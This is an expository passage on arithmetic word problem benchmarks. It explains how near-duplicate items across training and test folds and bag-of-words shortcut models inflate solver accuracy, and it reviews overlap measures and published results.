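# Shortcuts in math word problem benchmarks: near-duplicate items and models that ignore the question

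## Arithmetic word problems, their test sets and how solvers are scored

An arithmetic word problem is a short story with numbers in it, followed by a question that the reader answers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing some of those numbers. Schools use these problems to check that children can connect a calculation with a situation, and computer scientists have written programs to solve them since the 1960s. Early programs, such as Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT (1964), matched the text against handwritten rules. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022) dates the turn to statistical methods to 2014, and neural networks followed from about 2017. By 2020 the best programs answered more than four in five of the problems in a widely used English test set. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra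 and Goyal, 2021) showed that programs could answer most of the same problems without any information about word order, or with the question deleted.

In one example problem, Jack starts with 8 pens and Mary with 5, and Jack gives Mary 3 of his. How many pens does Jack have now? The last sentence is the question, which states the unknown quantity to find. Everything before it is the body, which tells the story and gives the numbers. A solver has to use both to produce an expression made of numbers from the text and arithmetic operators, here 8 - 3. This expression doesn't use Mary's 5 pens, but if the question asked how many pens Mary has now, the same body would require 5 + 3.

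An equation template is an expression with its numbers replaced by placeholders. The template for Jack's pens is a - b. Very different stories can share a template. *MAWPS* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Roy and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind one of the test sets described below, gives the examples (12 × 2) + 7 and (6 × 15) + 105, which both have the template (a × b) + c.

### Scoring

Patel and colleagues score solvers by execution accuracy, the share of problems whose predicted expression evaluates to the annotated answer. Any expression with the correct value earns credit, so for Jack's pens, 5 + 3 - 3 would score the same as 8 - 3. Sundaram and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, equation accuracy, which compares the predicted equation with the annotated one symbol by symbol. It can penalise a solver for writing 3 + 5 where the annotator wrote 5 + 3, and most papers use execution accuracy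 instead.

The older test sets hold only one or two thousand problems, so researchers use five-fold cross-validation, which lets every problem serve for both training and testing. They divide the set into five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The reported accuracy is the average over the five rounds. ASDiv-A, for example, has 1,218 problems, split into four parts of 238 and one of 266. With this method, the training problems always come from the same collection as the test problems.

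Interpreting a solver's accuracy also requires knowing the majority template baseline, which is the accuracy reached by always predicting the most frequent equation template, whatever the problem. Patel and colleagues report a baseline of 17.7% on MAWPS and 21.2% on ASDiv-A. Although this method ignores the problem text, on MAWPS it does far better than picking one of the 39 templates at random, which would be correct less than 3% of the time.

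### The test sets

MAWPS (short for "MAth Word ProblemS") consists largely of problem sets that earlier papers had published. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues combined these with problems from various websites, for a total of 3,320. The parts differ a lot in difficulty. AddSub has 395 addition and subtraction problems, SingleOp has 562 that need one operation, and MultiArith has 600 that need several steps. SingleEq has 508 problems with one equation each. The largest part, SimulEq-L, has 1,155 algebra problems, some of which need two or more equations. Papers on arithmetic solvers usually use 2,373 of the MAWPS problems, which *Graph-to-Tree Neural Networks for Learning Structured Input-Output Translation* (2020) describes as those whose equation has a single unknown.

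Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues note that many problems in this field come from websites where users submit them, which can lead to ungrammatical wording. They quote one problem in which a "cage cost her $10.97 with a $20 bill". Their repository includes a grammar filter for such problems and tools for selecting problems that are less similar to each other.

ASDiv also came from the web, but its makers edited it more heavily. Miao, Liang and Su (2021), in *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers*, collected problems from 28 websites and dropped or rewrote any that closely resembled one they already had. That left 2,305 problems of 24 types, from the first to the sixth grade. They did not use crowd workers, warning that poorly controlled annotation can produce a poor corpus, and instead hired one research assistant with a master's degree to add the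 type, the grade and any missing equations and answers. A program then checked that each equation gave the recorded answer.

ASDiv-A is the arithmetic part of ASDiv. Miao and colleagues kept the problems that need only the four basic operations, require no number from outside the text (such as the number of days in a week), and use no number twice. Most of the 1,218 remaining problems are at fourth-grade level or below.

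GSM8K is the only one of the three whose problems were commissioned. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues created it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They first hired freelancers on Upwork to write about a thousand problems with solutions, then used the data-labelling company Surge AI for the rest. The dataset has 8,500 problems, in a fixed split of 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps to solve, and the solutions are in ordinary sentences. A solver therefore has no single expression to predict, and Cobbe and colleagues check only its final answer. They concede that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and this method counts them as correct, as execution accuracy does.

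Cobbe and colleagues wanted each problem to be "relatively unique" because accuracy on unseen problems is then more informative about a model. They told the writers not to reuse settings or templates, computed how similar each pair of problems was, and gave the writers feedback based on the results. The language model GPT-3 generated seed questions, which the writers could copy, adapt or ignore. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team repaired or discarded problems with conflicting answers. In a second check on a smaller sample, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems.

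Problems written by paid workers can still be repetitive. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AQuA-RAT, an earlier crowdsourced set of 100,000 problems, reuses templates heavily. The precautions Cobbe and colleagues took probably did more for GSM8K than hiring people did. GSM8K was hard when it appeared. OpenAI reported that a small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test from it, and that its own system scored 55% on the same problems.

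### Three neural solvers

The relevant accuracies on MAWPS and ASDiv-A come mainly from three neural networks: Seq2Seq, GTS and Graph2Tree. Each has an encoder that turns the problem text into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder that builds an arithmetic expression from them.

Seq2Seq, short for "sequence to sequence", treats the task much like translation from English into arithmetic. In the version that Patel and colleagues use, the encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the text word by word in both directions and keeps a running summary of it. A second LSTM then produces the expression one symbol at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention weights every input word, so the next symbol can depend more on some words than on others. The design isn't specific to mathematics, so the network has to learn from its training examples that an operator needs a number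 or expression on each side.

GTS, introduced in *A Goal-Driven Tree-Structured Neural Model for Math Word Problems* (Xie and Sun, 2019), builds the expression as a tree. It starts from the overall goal of the problem, chooses an operator that splits it into two smaller goals, and keeps splitting until a known number satisfies each one. For example, a problem might ask for the total earnings of a shop that sells 348 of its 470 teddy bears at $23 each and the rest at $17 each. The expression is 348 × 23 + (470 - 348) × 17. The decoder places the plus sign first, then completes the left branch, 348 × 23. In the right branch, it places a multiplication sign, builds the subtraction beneath it and ends with 17. It uses a summary of the finished left branch to help choose the right one. The output is always a well-formed expression, whereas a symbol-by-symbol decoder can produce malformed ones.

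Graph2Tree keeps this kind of decoder and changes the encoder. Zhang, Wang and colleagues presented it in *Graph-to-Tree Learning for Solving Math Word Problems* (2020), which is also the source of the teddy bear example. (A different model, in the 2020 paper that explains the figure of 2,373, is also called Graph2Tree.) They thought earlier networks lost track of what each number stood for, so they added two graphs, or networks of links between words and numbers. The first links each number to the words that describe it, so 348 is linked to "teddy", "bears" and "sold". The second has an arrow from every larger number to every smaller one, to discourage expressions such as 348 - 470. On Math23K, a Chinese set, they counted 7 wrong answers that came from putting numbers in the wrong order, against 27 for GTS. The second graph helps because answers to school problems are seldom negative, whatever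 the story says.

Patel and colleagues trained each solver in two ways. "From scratch" means that the network learns its word vectors from the word problems alone. In the other version it receives vectors from RoBERTa, a language model that has already learned from a large amount of general text. Their execution accuracies, in percent and under five-fold cross-validation, were:

| Solver | MAWPS, from scratch | MAWPS, with RoBERTa | ASDiv-A, from scratch | ASDiv-A, with RoBERTa |
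|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | 79.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 | 76.9 |
| GTS | 82.6 | 88.5 | 71.4 | 81.2 |
| Graph2Tree | 83.7 | 88.7 | 77.4 | 82.2 |

RoBERTa helps Seq2Seq, the simplest of the three solvers, the most. Seq2Seq gains 21 points on ASDiv-A, while Graph2Tree gains fewer than 5. With RoBERTa, all three solvers score within two points of each other on MAWPS, so the trees and graphs add little there. Implementation details can matter more than the type of solver. Zhang and colleagues list an earlier sequence-to-sequence model at 59.5% on MAWPS, 20 points below the Seq2Seq that Patel and colleagues trained from scratch.

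### From high scores to doubts about them

The best accuracies, 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A, are four to five times the majority template baseline. Accuracy had risen steadily for years, and Patel and colleagues report that many researchers considered elementary problems with one unknown "solved". Researchers turned to problems with several unknowns, geometry and probability. Even at face value, the scores didn't justify calling the simpler problems solved, since the best solver still got about one in nine wrong on MAWPS and more than one in six on ASDiv-A. There was also a more serious doubt about the problems it got right.

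That doubt is about construct validity, the degree to which a test score measures the ability it is taken to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) traces the idea to a 1955 psychology paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Psychologists cannot observe a personality trait directly, so they have to argue that a questionnaire captures it, and mathematical ability in a machine poses the same difficulty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) splits a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, a task that stands in for it and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Even a perfectly accurate metric does not measure reasoning if a model can do the task without it. Of the 445 language-model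 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity.

A task can fail by allowing shortcuts, which are rules that give correct answers on a test set by using a feature that does not determine the answer in general. Sundaram and colleagues mention an image classifier that reports a sheep wherever there is grass, because the sheep in its training pictures stood on grass. For word problems, "subtract when somebody gives something away" would be a shortcut. If Jack gives Mary some pens, the rule works when the question asks how many Jack has left, but fails when it asks how many Mary has now.

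Researchers had already found shortcuts in a neighbouring field, natural language inference, in which a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67% of the test items in SNLI, a standard dataset, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

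The cause was the way the datasets were made. Crowd workers saw a premise and had to write one hypothesis of each kind, and they fell into habits. To write a contradiction, they often added "no" or "nobody". To write a sentence that followed from the premise, they replaced a specific word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Models that saw both sentences also benefited from these habits. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the classifier that saw only the hypothesis got right, and 72.7% on the others. Some of that gap may only mean that the second group was harder, but Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its progress.

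The problem also occurs in datasets generated by language models, not just those written by crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on a set that GPT-4 generated. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a simple classifier used single words and negations to predict, with over 78% accuracy, which hypotheses a hypothesis-only model would label with high confidence. Patel and colleagues knew of no study before their own that had looked for this kind of pattern in word problems.

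Sets of word problems from the web contain near-duplicates, which are problems whose text matches another's except for small changes such as names, numbers or a few words. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues describe several problems about selling tickets to a play in which only the numbers of adult and child tickets differ. Miao and colleagues treat two problems as identical if they differ only in names or quantities, and argue that sets full of such pairs make solvers look better than they are. Under five-fold cross-validation, one ticket problem can be in the training folds while another is in the test fold, so a solver can reuse the first one's template with the new numbers.

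## How near-duplicate problems enter a test set and how overlap is measured

Schoolbooks and worksheet sites drill one kind of calculation by repeating the same exercise with new names and numbers, so problems collected from such sites include near-duplicates. MathQA contains 37,000 multiple-choice problems of the sort found in the GRE and GMAT admission exams. Miao and colleagues found 105 in which the reader has to calculate a train's length from its speed and the number of seconds it takes to pass a pole. These problems differ only in the two numbers and in whether the request begins with "what is" or "find".

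Merging collections can bring in more copies, because researchers have often taken problems from the same sources. *How Well Do Computers Solve Math Word Problems?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2016) lists three earlier sets with problems from one tutoring site, algebra.com.

Random splitting then spreads near-duplicates across the training and test data. With five random folds, a test problem's only near-duplicate has about a four in five chance of being in the training folds. If the problem has k near-duplicates, the chance that at least one is in the training folds is 1 - (1/5)^k, which is 96% for two and over 99% for three. For the train problems, an overlap is almost certain. Keeping all versions of a problem in the same fold prevents this. Patel and colleagues did so when they cross-validated on a set they had made by editing 100 existing problems. Problems from the web come with no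 record of which were adapted from which, so researchers have to estimate from the text which ones are related.

### Copying the nearest training problem

A solver that can only copy from similar training problems can show how much near-duplicates help. Huang and colleagues built one called SIM. It represents each problem by its words, giving rare words more weight, then finds the training problem with the most similar words and uses that problem's equation template. To decide where each number goes, it searches all training problems with the same template for the one that needs the fewest word changes to become the new problem, and copies its arrangement of numbers.

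In their example, sending a package overnight costs $3.60 for up to six ounces, plus $0.45 for each additional ounce, and the reader must find the weight of a package whose postage is $7.65. Suppose the nearest training problem has the template a + b × (x - c) = d, and a similar problem with the same template mentions 3.5, 5, 0.5 and 6.5, in that order, and has the equation 3.5 + 0.5 × (x - 5) = 6.5. SIM puts each new number in the place of its counterpart and gets 3.60 + 0.45 × (x - 6) = 7.65, so x is 15 ounces. It does not analyze grammar or represent what an ounce or a charge is.

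Huang and colleagues tested SIM on SimulEq-S, the 514 algebra problems in MAWPS that other papers call Alg514. They also tested it on Dolphin18K, their own collection of about 18,000 problems from the website Yahoo! Answers. They compared it with two trained statistical solvers, KAZB and ZDC. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test problems | KAZB | ZDC | SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq-S | 68.7 | 79.7 | 71.2 |
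| Dolphin18K, only the templates of SimulEq-S, in similar numbers | 50.0 | 52.7 | 43.0 |
| Dolphin18K, only the templates of SimulEq-S, all 2,021 problems | 29.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Dolphin18K, all linear problems | did not finish | 17.9 | 18.4 |

On the whole of Dolphin18K, including nonlinear problems, SIM scored 16.7%. On SingleEq it scored 49.0%.

SimulEq-S suits a copying program for two reasons, which the middle rows of the table help to separate. One is that it has few templates. Its makers discarded every template with fewer than six problems, so the training folds nearly always contain the template that a test problem needs. Upadhyay and Chang report in *DRAW* that a single template covers more than a quarter of SimulEq-S. They kept the rare templates in their own set of 1,000 problems, also called DRAW, which has 4.3 problems per template, compared with 21.4 in SimulEq-S.

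The other reason is the wording. When Huang and colleagues tested SIM on a subset of Dolphin18K with the same 28 templates in roughly the same numbers, it still scored 28 points lower than on SimulEq-S. More varied wording probably accounts for much of this drop. Errors in the data must account for some of it, because a program extracted most of the Dolphin18K answers and equations from users' replies and about one in ten was wrong, but that error rate is too low to explain the whole drop.

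In *Data-Driven Methods for Solving Algebra Word Problems*, Robaidek, Koncel-Kedziorski and Hajishirzi (2018) answered each test problem by copying the template of the training problem that shared the largest proportion of words with it. This method got 45.6% right on MAWPS, which is often used to test arithmetic solvers, more than twice the majority template baseline. It scored 43.5% on DRAW and 47.2% on the Chinese set Math23K. When they compared averaged word vectors instead of the words themselves, accuracy on MAWPS fell to 38.8%.

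No copying method could have scored above 84.8% on MAWPS, because the remaining problems had templates that did not occur in the training data. Robaidek and colleagues count 317 templates in MAWPS, while Patel and colleagues count 39, because Robaidek and colleagues' templates also record which number in the text fills which place in the equation. The copying program therefore had to find a similar training problem whose numbers fill the equation in the same order.

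Copying thus solves somewhat under half of MAWPS, well short of the 80% to 89% that the neural solvers reach. In the same experiments, a network trained to choose among known templates scored 62.8%, so it had learned something from the training problems beyond what the nearest one supplies. Wang, Liu and Shi (2017) used copying deliberately in *Deep Neural Solver for Math Word Problems*. They combined a neural network with a program that retrieves similar training problems, and accuracy went up.

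### Average overlap between pairs of problems

The MAWPS repository has a measure of repetition built in. For each problem p, Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues form the set W(p) of its different words and different pairs of neighbouring words (unigrams and bigrams). The lexical overlap of two problems is the Jaccard similarity of their sets, meaning the number of items they share divided by the number that occur in either:

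PairLex(p, q) = |W(p) ∩ W(q)| / |W(p) ∪ W(q)|

One short problem reads, "A theatre sold 40 adult tickets and 25 child tickets. How many tickets did it sell?" It has 14 different words and 14 different pairs of adjacent words, or 28 items, counting numbers as words and pairing words only within a sentence. Changing 40 to 60 and 25 to 35 gives a new problem that also has 28 items. The two problems share 12 words and 10 pairs, because each changed number breaks two pairs. Their overlap is 22 / (28 + 28 - 22) = 22/34, or about 0.65, which is far below 1 even though most readers would call the problems the same.

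Suppose instead that the numbers stay at 40 and 25 and the question becomes "How many more adult tickets than child tickets did it sell?" This version has 33 items and shares 27 of them with the original, which gives 27 / (28 + 33 - 27) = 27/34, or about 0.79. It requires subtraction instead of addition, yet it scores as more similar to the original than the previous version did. Lexical overlap can therefore only suggest that two problems have the same solution. Sundaram and colleagues call pairs with similar language but different mathematics one of the main difficulties for solvers.

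The lexical overlap of a whole set is the average of PairLex over all pairs of problems. It ranges from 5.7% to 9.4% for the parts of MAWPS. A set with such low overlap can still contain many near-duplicates, because the average is mostly over unrelated pairs. If each of the 508 problems in SingleEq had exactly one identical twin, the twins would make up 254 of 128,778 pairs and would raise the average by less than 0.2 percentage points. A copying solver under random five-fold cross-validation would still find the twin in its training data about four times out of five.

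Template overlap works the same way, except that a pair scores 1 if the two problems have the same template and 0 if they don't. The average is the chance that two problems drawn at random share a template. It is 37.2% for AddSub, 17.9% for SingleEq and 3.3% for SimulEq-L, whose equations are more complex.

Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues use both measures to pick less repetitive subsets. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so their program works greedily. It starts with a random problem and keeps adding the one with the least total overlap with those already chosen, until the subset is large enough. To reduce template overlap, it adds problems with new templates until none are left, then problems whose templates are rarest in the subset so far. Choosing half of each set this way lowers lexical overlap by around a fifth. The reduction in template overlap ranges from almost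 nothing in SingleOp (25.4% to 24.7%) to 97% in SimulEq-L.

### Distance to the closest relative

Miao and colleagues built a measure for ASDiv that looks at each problem's closest relative instead of the average pair. They first replace names and numbers with placeholders, reduce words to their dictionary forms and drop very common words. Then they compare problems by BLEU, a score from machine translation that rises with the number of word sequences, here up to four words long, that one text shares with another. BLEU depends on which text serves as the reference, so they average the two directions. The lexicon diversity of problem i is

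LD(i) = 1 - max over j ≠ i of [BLEU(i, j) + BLEU(j, i)] / 2

A problem scores 0 for diversity if another problem is identical to it after this clean-up, and close to 1 if nothing in the set resembles it. In MathQA, 85% of the problems score 0, compared with 28% in IL, 22% in AI2, 20% in ALGES and none in ASDiv. IL, AI2 and ALGES are other names for SingleOp, AddSub and SingleEq, so their duplicates are also in MAWPS. About 350 of the 1,465 problems in these three sets score 0, or nearly one in four.

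Sentence patterns repeat even more often. Miao and colleagues applied the same formula to sequences of parts of speech, in which "Mary has 5 books" becomes noun, verb, number, noun. The share of problems with an exact match was 87% for MathQA, 54% for IL, 46% for AI2, 33% for ALGES and 4% for ASDiv.

Problems with zero diversity can still have different solutions. Because names become placeholders, this measure treats "How many pens does Jack have now?" and "How many pens does Mary have now?" as the same question. If Jack gave Mary some pens, though, the first needs subtraction and the second addition. ASDiv's share of zero is by design, because its makers used this measure to decide which problems to drop or rewrite. They also compared each ASDiv problem only with others of its type, while in sets without type labels they compared each problem with all the others. A smaller pool can make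 a problem's closest match look more distant, but never closer. This matters little for exact duplicates, which would normally be of one type, but it may inflate ASDiv's average diversity of 0.49. MathQA averages 0.05, and Patel and colleagues, who dispute that lexical diversity measures a set's quality, put MAWPS at 0.26.

Similarity to the training data is what matters for test scores, so Miao and colleagues also compared test problems with training problems only. This changed the result for MathQA considerably. Under its official split, the average diversity was 0.85, the highest of all the sets. They suspected that the training and test sets each contained many problems that resembled others in the same set, and diversity within the test set was indeed low, at 0.27 compared with 0.57 for ASDiv. A solver that can handle one such problem will probably handle similar ones too, so the test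 contains fewer independent trials than its size suggests. When they randomly divided a cleaned part of MathQA into five folds, only 7% of its problems had a diversity of 0.5 or more relative to the training data, compared with 48% in ASDiv-A.

### What happens to accuracy when overlap falls

If solvers depend on relatives, accuracy should drop on a less repetitive set. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues tested this by halving two of their sets in three ways, including a random half as a control for the loss of data. Each set had its own solver, trained and tested within the chosen half by five-fold cross-validation. The accuracies in percent were:

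| Set | All problems | Random half | Half with low lexical overlap | Half with low template overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 72.2 | 67.2 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
| SimulEq-S | 68.7 | 66.8 | 61.1 | 59.9 |

Accuracy on SingleEq falls by 8.6 points on the half with low lexical overlap, but it falls by 5.0 points when the dataset is halved at random as a control. The 3.6-point difference is nine problems out of 254, about as much as chance alone would often produce. Low template overlap lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points more than random halving does. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters less than overlap, but their SingleEq figures don't support this.

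SimulEq-S gives them better support. Halving that set at random lowers the score by 1.9 points, while using the half with low lexical overlap lowers it by 7.6 and using the half with low template overlap lowers it by 8.8. The difference between the two sets makes sense, because the SimulEq-S solver, KAZB, matches each problem to a template from its training data, while the SingleEq solver assembles equations from parts. The selection also cut template overlap by 77% in SimulEq-S but only 39% in SingleEq.

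Even the random half does not control for difficulty. A program that selects problems unlike the rest will favor unusual wording and rare equations, and these problems may be harder regardless of the training data. A cleaner experiment would keep the test problems fixed and remove only similar problems from the training folds.

*Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving* (Roy and Roth, 2016) reports larger drops on AllArith, a dataset made by pooling earlier arithmetic sets. Roy and Roth pruned the pool until no two problems matched in more than 80% of their words and word pairs, which left 831 problems. They then used the MAWPS tools to select a subset of 415 problems with low lexical overlap and another of 415 with low template overlap. Their solver UnitDep, which checks that the units in an expression fit together, scored 81.7% on the full set, 68.9%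 on the lexical subset and 79.5% on the template subset. LCA++, a similar solver without the unit check, scored 79.4%, 63.6% and 74.7%.

Roy and Roth do not report results for a random half, but the template subset is a rough substitute because it is the same size as the lexical subset. UnitDep loses 2.2 points on the template subset and LCA++ loses 4.7, so a shortage of training data is unlikely to explain their losses of 12.8 and 15.8 points on the lexical subset, though problem difficulty could explain part of them. Because the pruning had already removed the closest pairs, these losses also suggest that solvers benefit from resemblances looser than near-duplication.

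The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *Mapping to Declarative Knowledge for Word Problem Solving*, Roy and Roth (2017) reran the solvers after correcting several ungrammatical sentences in AllArith. UnitDep fell from 79.7% on the full set to 71.3% on the lexical subset, and LCA++ fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Both drops were more than four points smaller than in the earlier run. A new solver that chose among handwritten rules, such as rules about transfers from one person to another, fell less, from 77.9% to 72.5%. It trailed UnitDep on the full set but beat it on the lexical subset, so the amount of repetition in a test set can change which solver scores highest.

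Miao and colleagues compared two separate datasets, MathQA-C and ASDiv-A. To make MathQA-C, they took 4,117 MathQA problems that need only the four basic operations and removed the 27% whose annotated formula did not give the annotated answer, which left 3,000. GTS, the tree-building network, scored 86% on MathQA-C, where 82% of the problems have zero diversity, and 68% on ASDiv-A, where none do.

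The 18-point gap is consistent with near-duplicates inflating scores, but the sets differ in other ways. The network trains on about 2,400 problems per round with MathQA-C and fewer than 1,000 with ASDiv-A. The inconsistent problems had to be removed, because a correct solution gets no credit when the listed answer is wrong, but removing them may also have made MathQA-C easier. In a sample of 30 such problems, two thirds had an incorrect formula, and some of those needed a calculation that MathQA's list of operations cannot express. The comparison also uses only GTS, because LCA++ and UnitDep failed to run on MathQA-C.

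Difficulty can matter more than diversity. The full ASDiv has almost the same average diversity as ASDiv-A (0.49 against 0.50), but GTS scores only 36% on it, 32 points lower than on ASDiv-A, because it includes types of problem, such as finding a greatest common divisor, that these solvers were not designed for. Miao and colleagues say that lower diversity goes with higher accuracy, but diversity cannot explain this difference in their own results.

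Training on one dataset and testing on another removes the near-duplicates that random folds would have put in the training set. When Patel and colleagues tested Graph2Tree this way, it solved 82% of MAWPS after training on ASDiv-A, and 73% of ASDiv-A after training on MAWPS. The amount of training data cannot explain the difference, since the model scored lower when trained on MAWPS, which has almost twice as many problems. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that ASDiv-A covers a wider range of problems. MAWPS may also just be easier, as the best cross-validated scores of 88.7% on MAWPS and 82.2% on ASDiv-A suggest.

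Changing the training set lowers those scores by only about 7 points on MAWPS and 9 on ASDiv-A. Near-duplicates within MAWPS therefore cannot explain most of the high scores on that set. Some ASDiv-A problems may closely resemble MAWPS problems, since both sets draw on school websites and Patel and colleagues do not report how much the sets overlap. The solver may also have learned patterns that hold in both sets even without shared problems, such as a word that nearly always accompanies the same operation.

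## Predicting the operation from single words without word order

Patel and colleagues built a bag-of-words model, which they call the constrained model, to find out how well a solver can do by associating single words with operations. The model receives the words of a problem but not their order.

### From words to an expression

Patel and colleagues started from Seq2Seq and replaced its encoder, in which the vector for "gave" also carries information about who gave and who received. The constrained model produces an expression without that information, in five steps:

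1. Each word becomes a vector. In one version the network learns these vectors from the word problems, and in the other they come from RoBERTa. RoBERTa normally adjusts a word's vector to the words around it, but the constrained model uses the vectors from before that adjustment, so "gave" has the same vector in every sentence.
2. A feed-forward network, f, converts each word vector x_i separately into a new vector, h_i = f(x_i).
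3. The average of these new vectors, (h_1 + ... + h_n) / n, becomes the starting state of the decoder.
4. The decoder compares its state with every h_i, and attention turns the results into weights a_1 to a_n, which add up to 1. The decoder chooses the next symbol of the expression from its state and the weighted sum a_1h_1 + ... + a_nh_n.
5. The chosen symbol updates the decoder's state, and step 4 repeats until the expression is complete.

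Suppose that Jack has 8 pens and the sentence "Jack gave 3 pens to Mary" becomes "Mary gave 3 pens to Jack". If the question asks how many pens Jack has now, the solution changes from 8 - 3 to 8 + 3. Both versions contain the same words, so they produce the same set of vectors h_i. The average of these vectors does not depend on their order, so the decoder starts in the same state for both problems. It then computes the same weighted sum and chooses the same first symbol, which leaves it in the same state again, and the same happens for every later symbol. The model therefore gives both problems the same expression and cannot solve both, however it is trained.

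### How the model can place the numbers

A model without word order can still put the numbers in the right order for subtraction and division, probably because of a preparation step called number mapping. *Translating a Math Word Problem to an Expression Tree* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes this step as the first stage of a sequence-to-sequence solver. Before training, a program replaces the numbers in each text with the tokens n1, n2 and so on, in order of appearance. In one of the paper's examples, Dan has 5 pens and 3 pencils, while Jessica has 4 more pens and 2 fewer pencils than he does. The four numbers become n1 to n4, and the solver has to produce the template n1 + n3 + n2 - n4 for Jessica's total. A program then puts the numbers back and calculates the answer, 10.

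These tokens are numbered in the order the numbers appear. Even in a bag of words, n1 is recognisable as the first number, so a model can learn to write n1 - n2 whenever the words suggest subtraction. Patel and colleagues do not describe this step, but their examples fit it. In all 20 of the constrained model's predictions that they print, the number that comes first in the text also comes first in the expression. In one problem, the 4 pens Joey uses come before the 9 he had to begin with, and the model outputs 4 - 9.

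Keeping the numbers in order of mention works as long as stories give the starting amount before the change, or the larger number before the smaller one. Suppose Ann has 9 plums and 4 figs, and the question asks how many more plums than figs she has. After number mapping, the text has n1 plums and n2 figs. If the story mentions the figs first, the text has n1 figs and n2 plums, which is the same bag of words. A model that correctly predicts n1 - n2 for the first version must therefore predict it for the second too, where it gives 4 - 9.

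The order of numbers in the training equations also affects the accuracy of solvers that do receive word order. Wang and colleagues rewrote the equations of Math23K in a standard form where the numbers follow the order of the text as closely as possible and brackets are unnecessary. The accuracy of their bidirectional LSTM rose from 59.6% to 66.7%.

### Accuracy on MAWPS and ASDiv-A

Patel and colleagues tested the constrained model with the same five-fold cross-validation as the full solvers. They also tested a Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, which does receive word order. The execution accuracies, in percent, were:

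| Model | MAWPS | ASDiv-A |
|---|---|---|
| Majority template baseline | 17.7 | 21.2 |
| Constrained model, from scratch | 75.1 | 46.3 |
| Constrained model, with RoBERTa | 77.9 | 51.2 |
| Transformer, from scratch | 77.9 | 52.1 |
| Seq2Seq, from scratch | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| Seq2Seq, with RoBERTa | 86.7 | 76.9 |
| Graph2Tree, with RoBERTa | 88.7 | 82.2 |

On MAWPS, the constrained model with RoBERTa vectors scores more than four times the majority template baseline and 11 points below the best full solver. On ASDiv-A, it scores about two and a half times the baseline but trails the best solver by 31 points.

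Graph2Tree differs from the constrained model in several ways, so these gaps do not isolate the value of word order. Seq2Seq trained from scratch is a better comparison because it differs from the constrained model mainly in its encoder. It leads by only 4.6 points on MAWPS and 9.2 on ASDiv-A. With RoBERTa, the lead grows to 8.8 and 25.7 points, probably because Seq2Seq can then use RoBERTa's context-dependent vectors.

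A network that receives word order may not learn to use it. The Transformer trained from scratch scores almost the same as the constrained model with RoBERTa, and only 3 to 6 points higher than the constrained model without it. Wang and colleagues suspected that even Math23K, with 23,162 problems, was too small to train a Transformer properly, and MAWPS and ASDiv-A are far smaller.

The constrained model scores 27 points higher on MAWPS than on ASDiv-A, although MAWPS has more complicated solutions. Its expressions average 1.78 operators, compared with 1.23 in ASDiv-A, and it has 39 equation templates to ASDiv-A's 19. Repetition probably explains part of the score gap, since *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) classes about 70% of the MAWPS training problems as near-duplicates of other problems in MAWPS or ASDiv-A. Near-duplicates contain nearly the same bag of words, so the constrained model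 can benefit from them just as a copying program does. Its MAWPS score therefore reflects both near-duplicates and the information in single words. The 51.2% on ASDiv-A is better evidence of how well single words predict the operation, because the makers of ASDiv had removed or rewritten the closest matches.

The words of a problem are sometimes enough to solve it, even without their order. For example, if Tim has 5 books and Mike has 7, and the question asks how many they have together, most readers could find the answer with the words in alphabetical order. The high score on MAWPS shows that its problems seldom require word order, but not that each correct answer came from an unreliable rule. The associations do fail badly on carefully edited problems. The constrained model scores 18.3% on SVAMP, a set that Patel and colleagues edited themselves.

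### Whether full solvers use word order

Patel and colleagues argue that a model as brittle as the constrained one should not be able to do well on the test sets. They do not claim that the full solvers also rely on single words. They do not report whether the constrained model and the full solvers get the same problems right, and two models that do could still reach their answers in different ways.

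An experiment in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Math Word Problem Solvers* (Kumar, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) suggests that the full solvers do depend on word order. The researchers moved the question to the front of each problem, joined it to the body with words such as "given that", and replaced pronouns with the names they referred to. The order of the numbers and the solution stayed the same. The input to a bag-of-words model would change only by the few added or replaced words.

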